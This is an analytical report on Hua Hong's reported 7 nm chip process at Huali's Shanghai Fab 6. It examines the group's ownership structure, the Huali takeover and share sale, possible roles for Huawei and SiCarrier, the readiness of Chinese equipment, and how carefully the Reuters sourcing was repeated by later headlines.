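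Registered capital is a nominal figure, and shareholders may pay more or less in cash, or pay in stages. There is also no proof that the investors meant the money for 7 nm, and 28 and 22 nm lines are expensive too. Still, $3.8 billion is about 70 times the listed company's 2025 profit, and it seems to have gone to the part of the group that could use it for a 7 nm line.

### Who owns Fab 6

Hua Hong has not named the new company. In April 2026, the exchange asked whether Hua Hong Group would still control other foundries after the takeover, and whether those foundries would compete with the listed company. In its reply, Hua Hong listed 15 other companies under the group's control, naming 13 and calling the other two "Company A" and "Company B".

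The law firm 通力律师事务所 checked this answer for the exchange. It found that Company A controls Company B and Huali Integrated Circuit, and that these three are the only other foundry businesses in the group. They work only below 40 nm and mainly make logic chips, with an emphasis on speed. Huali Integrated Circuit was a subsidiary of Huali Microelectronics until the split, so Company A is almost certainly the new company that took over the shareholdings.

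The ownership of Fab 6 then follows by elimination. Fab 6 makes 28 and 22 nm chips, and every foundry in the group that works below 40 nm belongs to Company A. Huali Integrated Circuit is the likeliest direct owner, though Hua Hong does not confirm this, and the 7 nm line could also belong to Company B. The structure since September 2026 is probably as follows:

- Hua Hong Group, under the control of Shanghai's state assets commission
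  - Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company
    - Fabs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9
    - Huali Microelectronics, with Fab 5
  - Company A, unlisted
    - Huali Integrated Circuit, probably with Fab 6
    - Company B

Hua Hong Group controls the listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, with a fairly small stake, which rose from about 20% before the takeover to 24.5% after the group received its new shares. The group probably holds about 64% of Company A, the same share it had in Huali Microelectronics at the time of the split. The listed company's Shanghai subsidiary received 2.5% of Company A, also matching its share in Huali. Unless the subsidiary has sold that stake, Hua Hong Semiconductor's shareholders indirectly own a very small part of the advanced business.

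Reuters attributed the 7 nm work to Huali Microelectronics, but its description fits Huali Integrated Circuit much better. Huali Microelectronics would have been a reasonable name for the whole business before the August 2025 split. Since then, the company with that name has had only the older processes.

### The purchase of Huali Microelectronics

The takeover had a motive unrelated to 7 nm. When Hua Hong Semiconductor listed in Shanghai in August 2023, it was competing for 65/55 and 40 nm orders with Huali Microelectronics, which belonged to the same group. Hua Hong Group promised investors it would end this competition. Hua Hong Semiconductor (华虹半导体) presents the purchase as the fulfilment of that promise in its summary of the deal, *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易报告书摘要（修订稿）* (2026).

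On 31 August 2025 Hua Hong Semiconductor announced a plan to buy Huali Microelectronics, and on 31 December it announced the price. Appraisers used market comparisons to value the whole company at 8.48 billion yuan, more than four times its book value of 2.0 billion. Hua Hong Semiconductor agreed to pay 8.27 billion yuan for 97.4988% of Huali, all in new shares at 43.34 yuan each. Hua Hong Semiconductor's Shanghai subsidiary already owned the remaining 2.5%. Hua Hong Group was to receive shares worth 5.39 billion yuan, the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Fund 1.33 billion, the Big Fund's second phase 0.87 billion and Guotou Xiandao 0.68 billion.

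The exchange sent its questions on 2 April 2026, and Hua Hong replied in May. An exchange committee approved the deal on 18 June. Hua Hong disclosed the securities regulator's consent on 8 July, according to *芯片巨头，重磅收购获证监会批复！* in the financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). The company completed the share issue to the sellers in September.

It then sold more shares for cash. The listing notice, 华虹宏力's *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易实施情况暨新增股份上市公告书* (2026), records the sale of 59,005,825 shares at 128.06 yuan each, registered on 3 December 2026. The sale raised about 7.56 billion yuan, the most the regulator had allowed. The cash investors paid almost three times the share price fixed in 2025 for the sellers of Huali Microelectronics. At 128.06 yuan each, the shares those sellers received would be worth about 24.4 billion yuan.

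Hua Hong Group cannot readily use this gain to fund a 7 nm line, because it has to keep its new shares for 36 months. The funds have to keep theirs for less time, generally 12 months.

### What the new money is for

华虹半导体 set out the planned spending in its reply to the exchange.

| Use | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| New line for back-side illuminated image sensors | 2,530 |
| Replacing and upgrading equipment at Fab 5 | 765 |
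| Developing a process for power-management chips | 562 |
| Repaying debt | 675 |
| Working capital and advisers' fees | 3,025 |
| Total | 7,556 |

None of these projects is for 7 nm chips. The largest is for back-side illuminated camera sensors, which lose less light because it enters from the side without wiring. Huali Microelectronics cannot do the back-side processing itself and has been paying Huali Integrated Circuit to do it. It plans to have its own line by 2027, partly with machines bought from Huali Integrated Circuit that originally cost 559 million yuan.

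That purchase is the only planned use of the share sale's proceeds that would send money to the advanced business. The amount is small compared with the cost of a 7 nm line, and Huali Integrated Circuit could spend it as it liked. Huali Integrated Circuit would also no longer need to do this work for Huali Microelectronics, which could free some space in its plant.

The working capital is the least specific item, but Hua Hong has limited it to the listed company and its wholly owned subsidiaries, which do not include Company A. The listed company also needs the money, because it expects to spend 40.9 billion yuan on plants and equipment from 2026 to 2028, including its part of a new plant, and forecasts a shortfall of 14.9 billion yuan over those years. Investors who bought the new shares to finance Chinese AI chips were therefore mostly financing camera sensors, power chips and loan repayments.

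### 7 nm and US restrictions in the filings

The research budgets also suggest that the 7 nm work is happening outside the listed company. Huali Microelectronics spent 245 million yuan on research in 2025, a quarter less than the year before, with more than half going to high-voltage processes for display drivers. Hua Hong Semiconductor spent 913 million yuan in the first half of 2026. The five research projects in its half-year report cover flash memory, power chips and 40 nm speciality processes, and none is a logic process finer than 40 nm.

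The exchange asked whether Huali Microelectronics relied on imported technology, outside licences or joint research. Hua Hong named imec, Cypress and suppliers of ready-made circuit designs, but not SMIC or Huawei. This does not contradict the reports of a licence from SMIC or a collaboration with Huawei, because the question covered only the company that Hua Hong Semiconductor was buying. The party to any such agreement is therefore probably Company A, which has no listed shares and publishes no comparable reports.

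Neither the lawyers' opinion nor Hua Hong's answer about competing foundries mentions 7 nm, even though both deal directly with the group's processes below 40 nm. The exchange also told the financial adviser to look into any doubts the media had raised about the deal. In May 2026, two months after Reuters connected the purchase with 7 nm, the adviser answered that the media had raised none. It may have thought Reuters was reporting on the technology and not questioning the deal.

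Hua Hong is similarly vague about US restrictions. In the summary of the deal, it warned that "relevant countries" had introduced export controls on chipmaking equipment, materials and technology, and that worsening trade friction could harm Huali Microelectronics. In the risk factors section of its half-year report, 华虹宏力 says that it buys much of its main equipment and materials abroad, and that countries might change their export rules. This section does not name any country or mention the letters the US Commerce Department had used that spring to begin restricting equipment for Hua Hong.

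At the end of 2025, Huali Microelectronics held 299 million yuan of spare parts, about half of its stock of raw materials. When the exchange asked why inventories were so large, Hua Hong said it had built up a strategic reserve in case trade friction cut off supplies. It did this months before the American letters, at a plant whose finest process is 40 nm.

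## 2025: Huawei, SiCarrier and the Chinese equipment behind the process

The evidence that Huawei helped with Hua Hong's 7 nm process comes from three of the people who spoke to Reuters, and they said only that the two companies had been collaborating. Neither company responded to requests for comment. Huawei's needs and its reported work elsewhere are the only clues to what it contributed.

### Why Huawei would help a second foundry

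Since losing access to TSMC in 2020, Huawei has relied mainly on SMIC for advanced chips. It has to share SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity with other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, and it may pay several times as much for a working die as it would at TSMC. A second foundry would give Huawei more wafers and more bargaining power on price. It would also offer some protection if an accident or a shortage of spare parts stopped production at SMIC, although new American restrictions could easily hit both foundries.

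Huawei's need for wafers is also growing. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward its Ascend 960DT processor by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised upgrades every year until 2029. The announcement doesn't explain the collaboration, which was already under way in March, but it suggests that Huawei expects to find the manufacturing capacity somewhere.

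The only customer that Reuters named for Huali's 7 nm line is Biren, whose AI processors compete with Ascend. Huawei has little commercial reason to help a rival get its chips made. It might accept this in exchange for more capacity for itself, or the government might have asked it to help. Ahmad and Wagner state that SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong on government orders. Shanghai's state assets commission controls Hua Hong. A state project with Huawei as one of several contributors is at least as plausible as a private deal between Huawei and Hua Hong.

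### What the help could consist of

Engineers would probably be Huawei's most valuable contribution. A 7 nm process has thousands of steps that affect one another, and people who have already made one work can recognise a fault that might take a new team months to find. Huawei's chip designers must have spent years studying failed dies from SMIC. If Huawei runs its own 7 nm line, as the Financial Times has reported, it also employs people with direct manufacturing experience.

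Huawei could also provide Huali with a proven chip design. When a new design fails on a new process, engineers cannot easily tell which is at fault. If the chip already works at SMIC, the fault almost certainly lies in Huali's process or in the changes Huawei made to adapt the design to it. Huali could then compare its results with SMIC's, layer by layer.

Guaranteed orders would help cover the cost of production while yields are low. A foundry finds many defects only by making large numbers of wafers, and few customers want to pay for wafers whose dies mostly fail. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 and holds 60 dies. Each working die costs $833 at a yield of 20% and $333 at 50%. A customer that pays by the wafer bears the extra $500 per working die while the foundry improves its yield.

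Of the ways Huawei might have helped Huali, only the supply of equipment has been specifically reported. A fifth source told Reuters that domestic toolmakers, including "Huawei-backed" SiCarrier, had supported Huali's research and development, which began in 2025. Reuters did not report any Huawei tape-out, order or staff at Fab 6, so those forms of help are guesses.

### Plants linked to Huawei

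Huawei has reportedly helped other chip companies in similar ways. In May 2025 the Financial Times described three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, and named Huawei as the main force behind them. The newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*. Construction began in 2022. SiCarrier operates one plant and the memory-chip company SwaySure another, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. The Italian site TecnoAndroid reports that Huawei runs the third itself and intended to make 7 nm phone processors and Ascend chips there. This was Huawei's first attempt to manufacture advanced chips.

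The satellite images show that the plants went up quickly in the same distinctive style, but not who pays the staff or chooses the machines. The case for Huawei's control therefore depends on the Financial Times's unnamed sources. Industry experts told the newspaper that Huawei supported SiCarrier and SwaySure with investment, staff and technology. Huawei denies any connection with the two companies.

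DIGITIMES relayed a much larger count from the South Korean outlets The Elec and Quasarzone, which cited industry sources. They claimed that Huawei directly or indirectly controlled seven chip companies with 11 plants, or as many as 20 sites including research centres. The companies include SiEn in Qingdao, DGGMT in Dongguan, and Pensun, PXW and SwaySure in Shenzhen. "Indirect control" could mean anything from hidden ownership to a large supply contract.

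*Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026), a TechRadar article republished by ChinaTechNews, treats the US Entity List as the closest thing to official confirmation. It argues that the listings of Huawei's affiliates imply that American investigators regard them as one network. The listings are reasonable evidence of what US officials believe, but they fall well short of proof, because officials need only reasonable cause to list a company and rarely publish what they know.

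The evidence for a reported memory plant is even weaker. In July 2026, articles described a joint project between Huawei and SwaySure that could eventually supply HBM for Ascend processors. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* notes that nobody had independently confirmed the claims and many of the technical details came from a single account on X. Huawei has also denied operating the wider network of plants.

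Unlike these start-ups, Hua Hong is three decades old, its main shareholders are public, and Shanghai rather than Shenzhen controls it. Huawei could work closely with Huali without having any control over it.

### SiCarrier's origin and owners

SiCarrier (新凯来, Xinkailai) makes chip-manufacturing equipment in Shenzhen. It came out of a Huawei laboratory, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce. Some accounts date its founding to 2021 and others to 2022, perhaps because the group contains more than one company.

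SiCarrier formally belongs to the city of Shenzhen. *新凯来将亮相2026湾芯展 半导体装备赛道再引关注* (2026), from the local news site 深圳新闻网, names the city's Major Industry Investment Group as the controlling shareholder of SiCarrier's industrial machinery company. *实探2026湾芯展* (2026), a National Business Daily article republished by 东方财富网, reports that Shenzhen's state assets commission wholly owns SiCarrier's technology company through a holding company. When Reuters calls SiCarrier "Huawei-backed", it therefore probably means technical and commercial support rather than shares.

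SiCarrier also has connections to Huali that are independent of Huawei. Dai Jun, its technology chief in early 2025, was a supervisor of the second phase of the Big Fund and a director of SMIC, according to TrendForce (2025), which cites Securities Times. The same fund has invested in Huali. State investors could have brought the two companies together without Huawei, so SiCarrier's presence at Huali is only modest evidence of a Huawei role.

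The US Commerce Department put SiCarrier on the Entity List in December 2024. The listing makes it harder for SiCarrier to buy American components for its machines, but it does not stop a Chinese foundry from buying the finished machines.

### Patents, tools and orders

SiCarrier first attracted wide attention in 2023, with a patent for making 5 nm chips using only DUV machines. Making chips that small with DUV requires quadruple patterning for the finest wires, as in SMIC's N+3. Reuters later counted 92 patents filed by SiCarrier and its parent, including some on multi-patterning and on parts for DUV machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s Chip Tool Maker SiCarrier Reportedly Hits RMB65B Valuation, Secures Billion-Yuan Orders* (2025). These patents address the problem Huali has to solve, but patent offices don't check whether a plant can use a new idea with a decent yield. TSMC was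 already using quadruple patterning for its fins in 2018.

In March 2025, SiCarrier showed 31 products at the Semicon China trade fair in Shanghai, including tools for etching, deposition and inspection. The company described them as "100 per cent domestically controllable", according to Chen (2025) in *China’s new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions*. Tom's Hardware found that the catalogue included almost every type of wafer-processing tool. Most Chinese toolmakers specialise in one or two types.

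Accounts conflict on how many of these products were ready for use. 深圳新闻网 describes all 31 as suitable for mass production, while Wccftech relays a Reuters report that most had not yet entered production. The Reuters version is more convincing because the local news site appears to repeat the company's description. The products furthest along commercially were probably those that measure wafers and look for defects. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2025) says that SiCarrier had already sold some of these to leading Chinese plants.

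SiCarrier then looked for money to develop the rest. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the Shenzhen government planned to sell about a quarter of one SiCarrier unit for $2.8 billion, which valued the unit at 80 billion yuan ($11 billion). According to TrendForce (2025), most of the money would go to research, and the sale excluded the lithography business. By September, Chinese media put the value at 65 billion yuan, again without lithography.

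In September, according to TrendForce's summary, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported that SiCarrier had more than 10 billion yuan of orders and that its customers included SMIC and Hua Hong. SiCarrier expected revenue of 4.5 billion yuan in 2025 and 7.5 billion in 2026, so the orders would have covered most of two years' sales. Jiemian's sources did not say which Hua Hong plant was buying. Hua Hong's older plants also need etching and inspection tools, so Hua Hong's orders may have been unrelated to 7 nm.

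### The tests in Shenzhen and progress in 2026

A separate Reuters source said that SiCarrier had tested its equipment at a facility in Shenzhen in 2025. The source did not identify the facility or the tools. SiCarrier's plant is in Guanlan, and Huawei's 7 nm line is reportedly there too, which makes the district the obvious place for such tests. If SiCarrier used Huawei's line, it could have tried its tools on 7 nm wafers before sending the tools to Huali. Jiemian also reported a SiCarrier test facility in Shanghai, much closer to Fab 6.

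Testing away from the customer's plant makes sense because a faulty tool can contaminate every wafer that passes through it. A toolmaker usually starts with blank wafers, measuring how even the film or etch is and counting stray particles. Later, the foundry divides a batch of real wafers between the new tool and the one it already uses, then compares how the chips perform. It also has to run the new tool for weeks or months to see whether its results drift. A successful test in Shenzhen would have completed only part of this work.

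SiCarrier showed little public progress in 2026. At a Shenzhen trade fair in October, it displayed small models of its tools, as it had the year before, and none was a lithography machine. Its brochure listed two new inspection tools, according to 东方财富网's *2026湾芯展参展企业数量同比增长66%至上千家 新凯来公开两款新设备* (2026). One checks masks for defects, and the other scans wafers with many electron beams at once to find nanometre-scale and electrical faults. An employee said that SiCarrier had released all the products in the brochure, but did not say whether any plant was using them for 7 nm chips.

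### How ready Chinese tools are at 7 nm

Jiemian reported in September 2025 that Chinese suppliers had less than 10% of the domestic market in nine important categories of equipment, and almost none of it at 7 nm and below. Huali was developing its process by then.

A foundry can replace its machines gradually, and it can tolerate a slightly worse tool if it uses that tool for only a few steps. Suppose a good tool spoils 0.01% of the chips at each step and a less mature one spoils 0.1%. The foundry would lose about 4% of its working chips if it used the less mature tool for 50 steps, and more than a third if it used it for 500. A sensible foundry would therefore start with a few less critical steps.

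The table lists the main suppliers for each stage and how far the Chinese tools had come by late 2026.

| Stage | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Readiness at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Aishengna | Unproven, still in trials at 28 nm |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Kingsemi, Hefei Kaiyue | Possible, but a memory maker received the latest machine |
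| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura, SiCarrier | Good for many steps |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, ASM International | Naura, Piotech, AMEC, SiCarrier | Partial |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Hwatsing | New machine still in validation |
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron | ACM Research, Naura | Probably usable for some steps |
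| Inspection and measurement | KLA | SiCarrier | Some tools in use, the hardest tasks unproven |

### Lithography

China's most advanced lithography project has brought together several companies close to Huawei. Yuliangsheng, which came out of SiCarrier, helped develop a DUV immersion machine that SMIC began testing in 2025. Huawei was also testing it on its own production lines, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. A person quoted there describes Huawei as the project manager of the national DUV effort, which requires coordinating thousands of suppliers and customers and persuading foundries to risk their wafers on an unproven machine. If that description is right, Huawei might have played a similar role at Huali, bringing the foundry and the toolmakers together without supplying much itself.

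In July 2026, a source told Reuters that mass production of immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools had begun at Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company with teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older Chinese lithography company. The report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), says Aishengna was established in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan. Company and recruitment records show that it shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng. Two days before the Reuters report, The Information, an American technology outlet, reported that the manufacturer planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong Semiconductor and the memory maker CXMT.

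Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by the end of July, and plants were testing them for 28 nm production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Success at 28 nm would not make them suitable for 7 nm, which needs far more multi-patterning and more accurate alignment. Reuters' source said that the machines needed more testing and remained far behind ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase said that volume production depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

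*Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 in its headline as the date for the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm work. That date is very uncertain, and 12 years seems long for a country that already has immersion machines in trials. But those machines arrived too late to explain how Huali developed its process. Huali began work in 2025, and Biren was using the line for a tape-out by March 2026. Huali could have borrowed a Yuliangsheng prototype, but the simplest explanation is that it used ASML machines, as SMIC does.

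Huali would not have needed many immersion machines. If we roughly assume that each 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and that a machine can complete 3,000 a day, one machine could process 75 wafers a day, or about 2,250 a month. Two or three machines could then support the few thousand wafers a month that Huali planned to start with. Fab 6 already needs immersion machines for its 28 and 22 nm chips, so Huali could have moved some of them to the 7 nm line and accepted lower output of older chips.

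An Aishengna machine delivered to Hua Hong would not necessarily go to Fab 6. The Information named Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company, which owns plants that make 40 nm chips and probably doesn't own Fab 6.

The plant also needs machines to coat the wafer with photoresist and develop the printed pattern. In September 2026 the Chinese toolmaker Hefei Kaiyue supplied a memory chip maker with one that can work with immersion lithography and process up to 300 wafers an hour, according to *Hefei Kaiyue Deploys Flagship 12-Inch Coater-Developer to Advance Lithography Self-Reliance* (2026). The resist itself is a more serious weakness, because Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the immersion type, according to James. A plant with Chinese lithography machines would still depend on imported chemicals, mostly from Japan.

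### Etching and deposition

Chinese companies are strongest in etching. AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker founded by Silicon Valley veterans, has said for years that foreign customers use its etchers on lines as advanced as 5 nm. This is the best reason to doubt that the Chinese share of equipment at 7 nm was close to zero in 2025, although foreign customers used AMEC's tools for only certain etching steps.

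AMEC has a narrower record in deposition than in etching. Its staff told National Business Daily in October 2026 that its deposition tools came to market later than its etchers and that customers had installed some of them for advanced processes. 每经网's *“湾芯展”观察* (2026), from the newspaper's website, adds that AMEC planned more than 20 new deposition tools within five years, for logic chips from 7 nm to 3 nm and for memory. This plan suggests that AMEC did not yet have a deposition tool for every 7 nm step.

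Multi-patterning makes deposition and etching tools especially important for Huali, because each doubling of the lines depends on an even film and a clean etch. Good Chinese versions of these tools would therefore help with the extra patterning steps that plants without EUV need, even if the lithography machines came from ASML.

AMEC is also the toolmaker with the clearest public relationship with Hua Hong. At AMEC's anniversary celebration on 1 August 2026, Peng Bai, the chairman of Hua Hong's listed company, said that Hua Hong and AMEC had long worked together to introduce Chinese equipment on production lines. He promised more joint research and faster large-scale use, according to 财联社's *华虹宏力白鹏：将与中微长期深度协同* (2026). Bai did not mention 7 nm. He was speaking for a company whose finest process is 40 nm, a few months after Washington had begun restricting equipment for Hua Hong. His remarks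 confirm joint development, but they are weak evidence that AMEC tools are on the 7 nm line.

### Implantation, cleaning and inspection

每经网 ranks ion implanters with lithography machines among the equipment for which China depends most on foreign suppliers. In October 2026 the Chinese company Hwatsing showed a new implanter that it had developed in a year, with 95.6% of its parts made in China. Its staff described it as better than foreign competitors' machines. It was still in validation, and Hwatsing expected to install it at a customer's plant before the end of 2026, so Huali could not have relied on it to develop its process.

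Hwatsing is preparing for larger sales. In June 2026 华海清科 (Hwatsing, 2026) told the Shanghai exchange that it was making implanters in rented premises because it lacked space. It planned to put 1.34 billion yuan from a share sale into a Shanghai base for implanters and other tools. The base would give priority to customers in the Yangtze delta, where Huali is located, though Hwatsing did not name Huali in connection with the implanter.

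Huali has a well-established local supplier of cleaning tools in ACM Research, an American-listed company with its main operations in Shanghai. ACM has for years reported Hua Hong Group as one of its largest customers. Cleaning removes particles and leftover chemicals between other steps, and a plant does it so often that even moderately good Chinese tools could replace many imported ones. At 7 nm, the difficulty is cleaning the thin fins, which can bend or collapse as the liquid dries. A tool's success at 28 nm is little evidence that it can clean them without damage.

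Inspection may be the most serious gap after lithography. A foundry has to find a defect before it can remove the cause, so poor inspection slows improvement at every other step. Inspection is particularly important with quadruple patterning, which can leave uneven spacing between lines, known as pitch walking. SiCarrier has sold some inspection and measurement tools, but there are many kinds, and a plant could buy simple ones from SiCarrier while keeping KLA's machines for the hardest work. SiCarrier added its multi-beam tool to the brochure only in 2026, which suggests it was still filling gaps in its range after Huali had started.

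### How Chinese the Huali process is

Reuters reported that Huali had "support" from domestic suppliers, but said it could not determine which major equipment suppliers were involved. It did not claim that Huali had built its process with Chinese equipment alone. SiCarrier's support could range from one inspection tool on trial to dozens of machines on the line.

The word "domestic" also has several meanings in this industry. Global Times reported that the Chinese chip designer MetaX had put its C600 processor into mass production using an "entirely domestic" manufacturing process. That may mean only that a Chinese foundry made the chip, perhaps largely on foreign machines. Even a Chinese machine can contain foreign parts, as Hwatsing's 95.6% figure shows. The immersion machine that Yuliangsheng helped develop reportedly uses lenses from Zeiss, the German company that also supplies ASML.

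SMIC's history makes it unlikely that Huali's line uses only Chinese equipment. Koc and Hawkins (2024) reported in Bloomberg's *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC and Huawei relied on American technology for the phone processor they released in 2023. If Huali is using SMIC's process under licence, it has a strong reason to use the same machine models too, because its engineers would have to adjust the recipe again for each replacement.

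The US letters of April 2026 also suggest that the 7 nm line uses American machines, since Washington would have had little reason to restrict shipments to Hua Hong if American toolmakers had nothing to sell it. The letters do not prove this, because officials may have acted to prevent future sales. But Hua Hong says it buys much of its main equipment abroad, and Fab 6 was equipped for 28 and 22 nm when foreign tools were still easy to buy.

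Huali therefore most likely uses ASML lithography machines, foreign tools for the most difficult implantation and inspection, and Chinese tools for a growing number of etching, deposition and cleaning steps. It could run a few thousand wafers a month largely on machines it already owned. Expansion would be harder, because Huali would have to obtain more machines of every type, and Chinese lithography machines were still in trials at 28 nm.

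## March 2026: what Reuters reported and on what evidence

Most public knowledge of Huali's 7 nm process comes from one Reuters article published on 16 March 2026. The reporter, Fanny Potkin, attributed the new information to people who spoke anonymously because it was confidential. Reuters gave the number of people behind each claim but cited no documents, photographs or finished chips.

| Claim | Sources |
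|---|---|
| Hua Hong has developed technology that can make AI chips, and Huali is readying a 7 nm process in Shanghai | Four |
| Huawei has been collaborating on the technology | Three |
| Huali plans an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later | Two |
| The Chinese chip designer Biren is using the line for a tape-out | One |
| Research began at Fab 6 in 2025 with support from Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier, which tested its equipment in Shenzhen that year | One "separate source" |

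Reuters therefore probably spoke to five people in all. It described the first four only as familiar with the matter, so it isn't clear how independent they were. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they worked at four different companies, but little better than one person's account if they were colleagues who had all heard the same presentation. When fewer sources gave a detail, the others didn't necessarily disagree. An engineer at a toolmaker, for example, might know which machines Huali was testing but not who its customers were. Still, the two most informative details about Huali's progress, the start of research in 2025 and Biren's tape-out, each depend on one person, who could have been mistaken.

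Reuters said it could not determine how Hua Hong had reached this capability, how efficient its manufacturing was or which major equipment suppliers were involved. It gave no yield for Huali, and without one nobody can tell whether the line could make chips at a price customers would pay. Hua Hong Group, Huali, Hua Hong Semiconductor, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren did not respond to requests for comment. ASML said it does not comment on deliveries. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, because a Chinese chipmaker that confirmed such a project would risk new American restrictions.

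As background, the Reuters article misleadingly linked the 7 nm work to Hua Hong Semiconductor's plan to buy control of Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan. Neither the purchase nor the money seems to have been for 7 nm chips.

The Nikkei report on China's plans to expand its advanced output gives the central claim some support. According to a TrendForce summary published three weeks before the Reuters article, Nikkei wrote that Hua Hong had joined the move into advanced production as central and local governments pressed the main chipmakers to make more at home. In that summary, Nikkei did not connect Hua Hong with a particular plant or process, so Reuters could still describe the 7 nm work as previously unreported.

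Nikkei also described two chipmakers linked to Huawei that were preparing to make advanced chips. PXW in Shenzhen had become a base for Huawei's pilot production lines, and DGGMT in Dongguan was aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Hua Hong would be the second Chinese company with a 7 nm process only if no plant linked to Huawei developed one first.

If research began in 2025 and Biren was using the line by mid-March 2026, Huali went from starting research to making a customer's prototype in less than 15 months. That would be remarkably fast for a foundry whose plant had only made 28 and 22 nm chips. heise online thought it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process, and Ahmad and Wagner later said that SMIC was licensing it. Using SMIC's process would explain the speed, although Huali may also have done some of the work before 2025.

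### From a developed process to volume production

Reuters wrote in its first sentence that Hua Hong "has developed" the technology and in its second that Huali "is readying" the process. It also mentioned test production and a tape-out. The table gives the usual meaning of each term.

| Term | What the foundry has usually done | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Developed | Made working transistors and test circuits on some wafers | Get the same result on every wafer |
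| Readying | Anything between a first working recipe and the first sale | Depends on how far it has come |
| Tape-out | Received a customer's finished design for a first prototype | Make the prototype, test it and often make a corrected version |
| Test production | Run small batches to find defects and check reliability | Raise the yield to a level that customers accept |
| Volume production | Delivered chips regularly against orders | Add machines and keep improving the yield |

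The stages overlap, and customers' tape-outs often supply the chips for test production. In the Reuters article, "test production underway" appears only as a subheading, and Reuters did not attribute it to any source. The closest thing to test production in the text under that subheading is Biren's tape-out.

If the source was right about Biren, Huali had made real progress by March. As Hua Hong Semiconductor explained to the Shanghai exchange, a chip designer chooses the process generation when it first defines a product. The designer then works from a design kit, the set of rules and models for that process, and cannot have the finished design made on a line of another generation. Biren would therefore have needed a kit for Huali's process or for a closely compatible one, such as SMIC's. A foundry cannot write a reliable kit until it knows fairly well how its transistors behave.

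A tape-out in mid-March would still have left little time for volume production in 2026. Processing a wafer takes more than three months, so Biren could hardly have had its first dies before mid-June or tested them in finished packages before July. If Biren then needed a month to correct the design, the revised chips would have left the plant in November at the earliest.

The figure of a few thousand wafers a month is planned capacity, and output comes later. For example, Peng Bai, the chairman of Hua Hong's listed company, said on an earnings call on 14 May 2026 that he expected the company's second plant in Wuxi to reach full capacity in the third quarter of 2026, but full output only around the end of the year (machine transcript in 業績會第一現場, *華虹半導體2026Q1業績直播*, 2026). Its third plant there, which will mostly run 40 nm processes, would need a year and a half to two years after its first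 output to install all its capacity. Huali could therefore meet its reported target for the end of 2026 before delivering any AI processors.

### How headlines changed the claim

Many outlets repeated the Reuters article, and some strengthened its claims. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) stayed close to the original wording. Another site ran the same text under the title *China's No. 2 Chipmaker to Begin Producing 7-Nanometer AI Chips*. heise online's headline said that Hua Hong "reportedly starts 7nm production", though the article expected production to increase only towards the end of the year. The strongest version was The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*. Its text still said Huali was preparing for production, but it stated Biren's use of the line as fact, without mentioning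 that the claim came from one anonymous person.

Financial sites shifted the story from a manufacturing process to factory output. Deep News' *Semiconductor Stocks Surge on Positive Industry Developments* and AllMind's *HUA HONG SEMI Soars ~6%* both said Huali was preparing for "mass production", a term Reuters used only to explain what follows a tape-out. Newsquawk's *Hua Hong Semiconductor (1347 HK) develops 7-nanometer chip production technologies* presented the anonymous claims as an "announcement" by the listed company, which had made no such announcement.

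domain-b's *China’s No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance* got the money wrong as well. It wrote that Hua Hong Semiconductor had "secured" the 7.56 billion yuan in late 2025, about a year before the company actually sold the shares. It was more cautious than Reuters about Biren, which it put among several firms that were reportedly "exploring" the process. None of these articles adds evidence, because they all go back to the same few people.

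### Share prices and first assessments

Hua Hong Semiconductor's shares rose sharply on the day of the report. *BUZZ-China's Hua Hong surges on advanced chipmaking technologies*, a market note by Kwok, reported that the Hong Kong shares were up 6.3%, on course for their biggest daily gain since 28 January, and the Shanghai shares were up 3%. Deep News later reported gains of more than 7% and 10% respectively. An updated version of the Reuters article said the shares had risen 12%, without naming the exchange. The figures probably differ because the outlets checked at different times of day. Biren's shares were up 4.65% when AllMind reported.

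The rally spread to other chipmakers. According to RTHK's *HK rallies as mainland up on chip breakthrough hopes* (2026), it helped mainland Chinese shares recover losses that afternoon, while investors were worried about the war in Iran. Hong Kong's technology index closed 2.7% higher, but Shanghai's main index still ended slightly down.

Investors had another reason to buy chip shares that day. Deep News also reported that several foundries making older chips planned to raise prices by 10% or more, possibly from April. These increases would help Hua Hong Semiconductor directly, whereas it has only a tiny indirect stake in the company that probably owns Fab 6.

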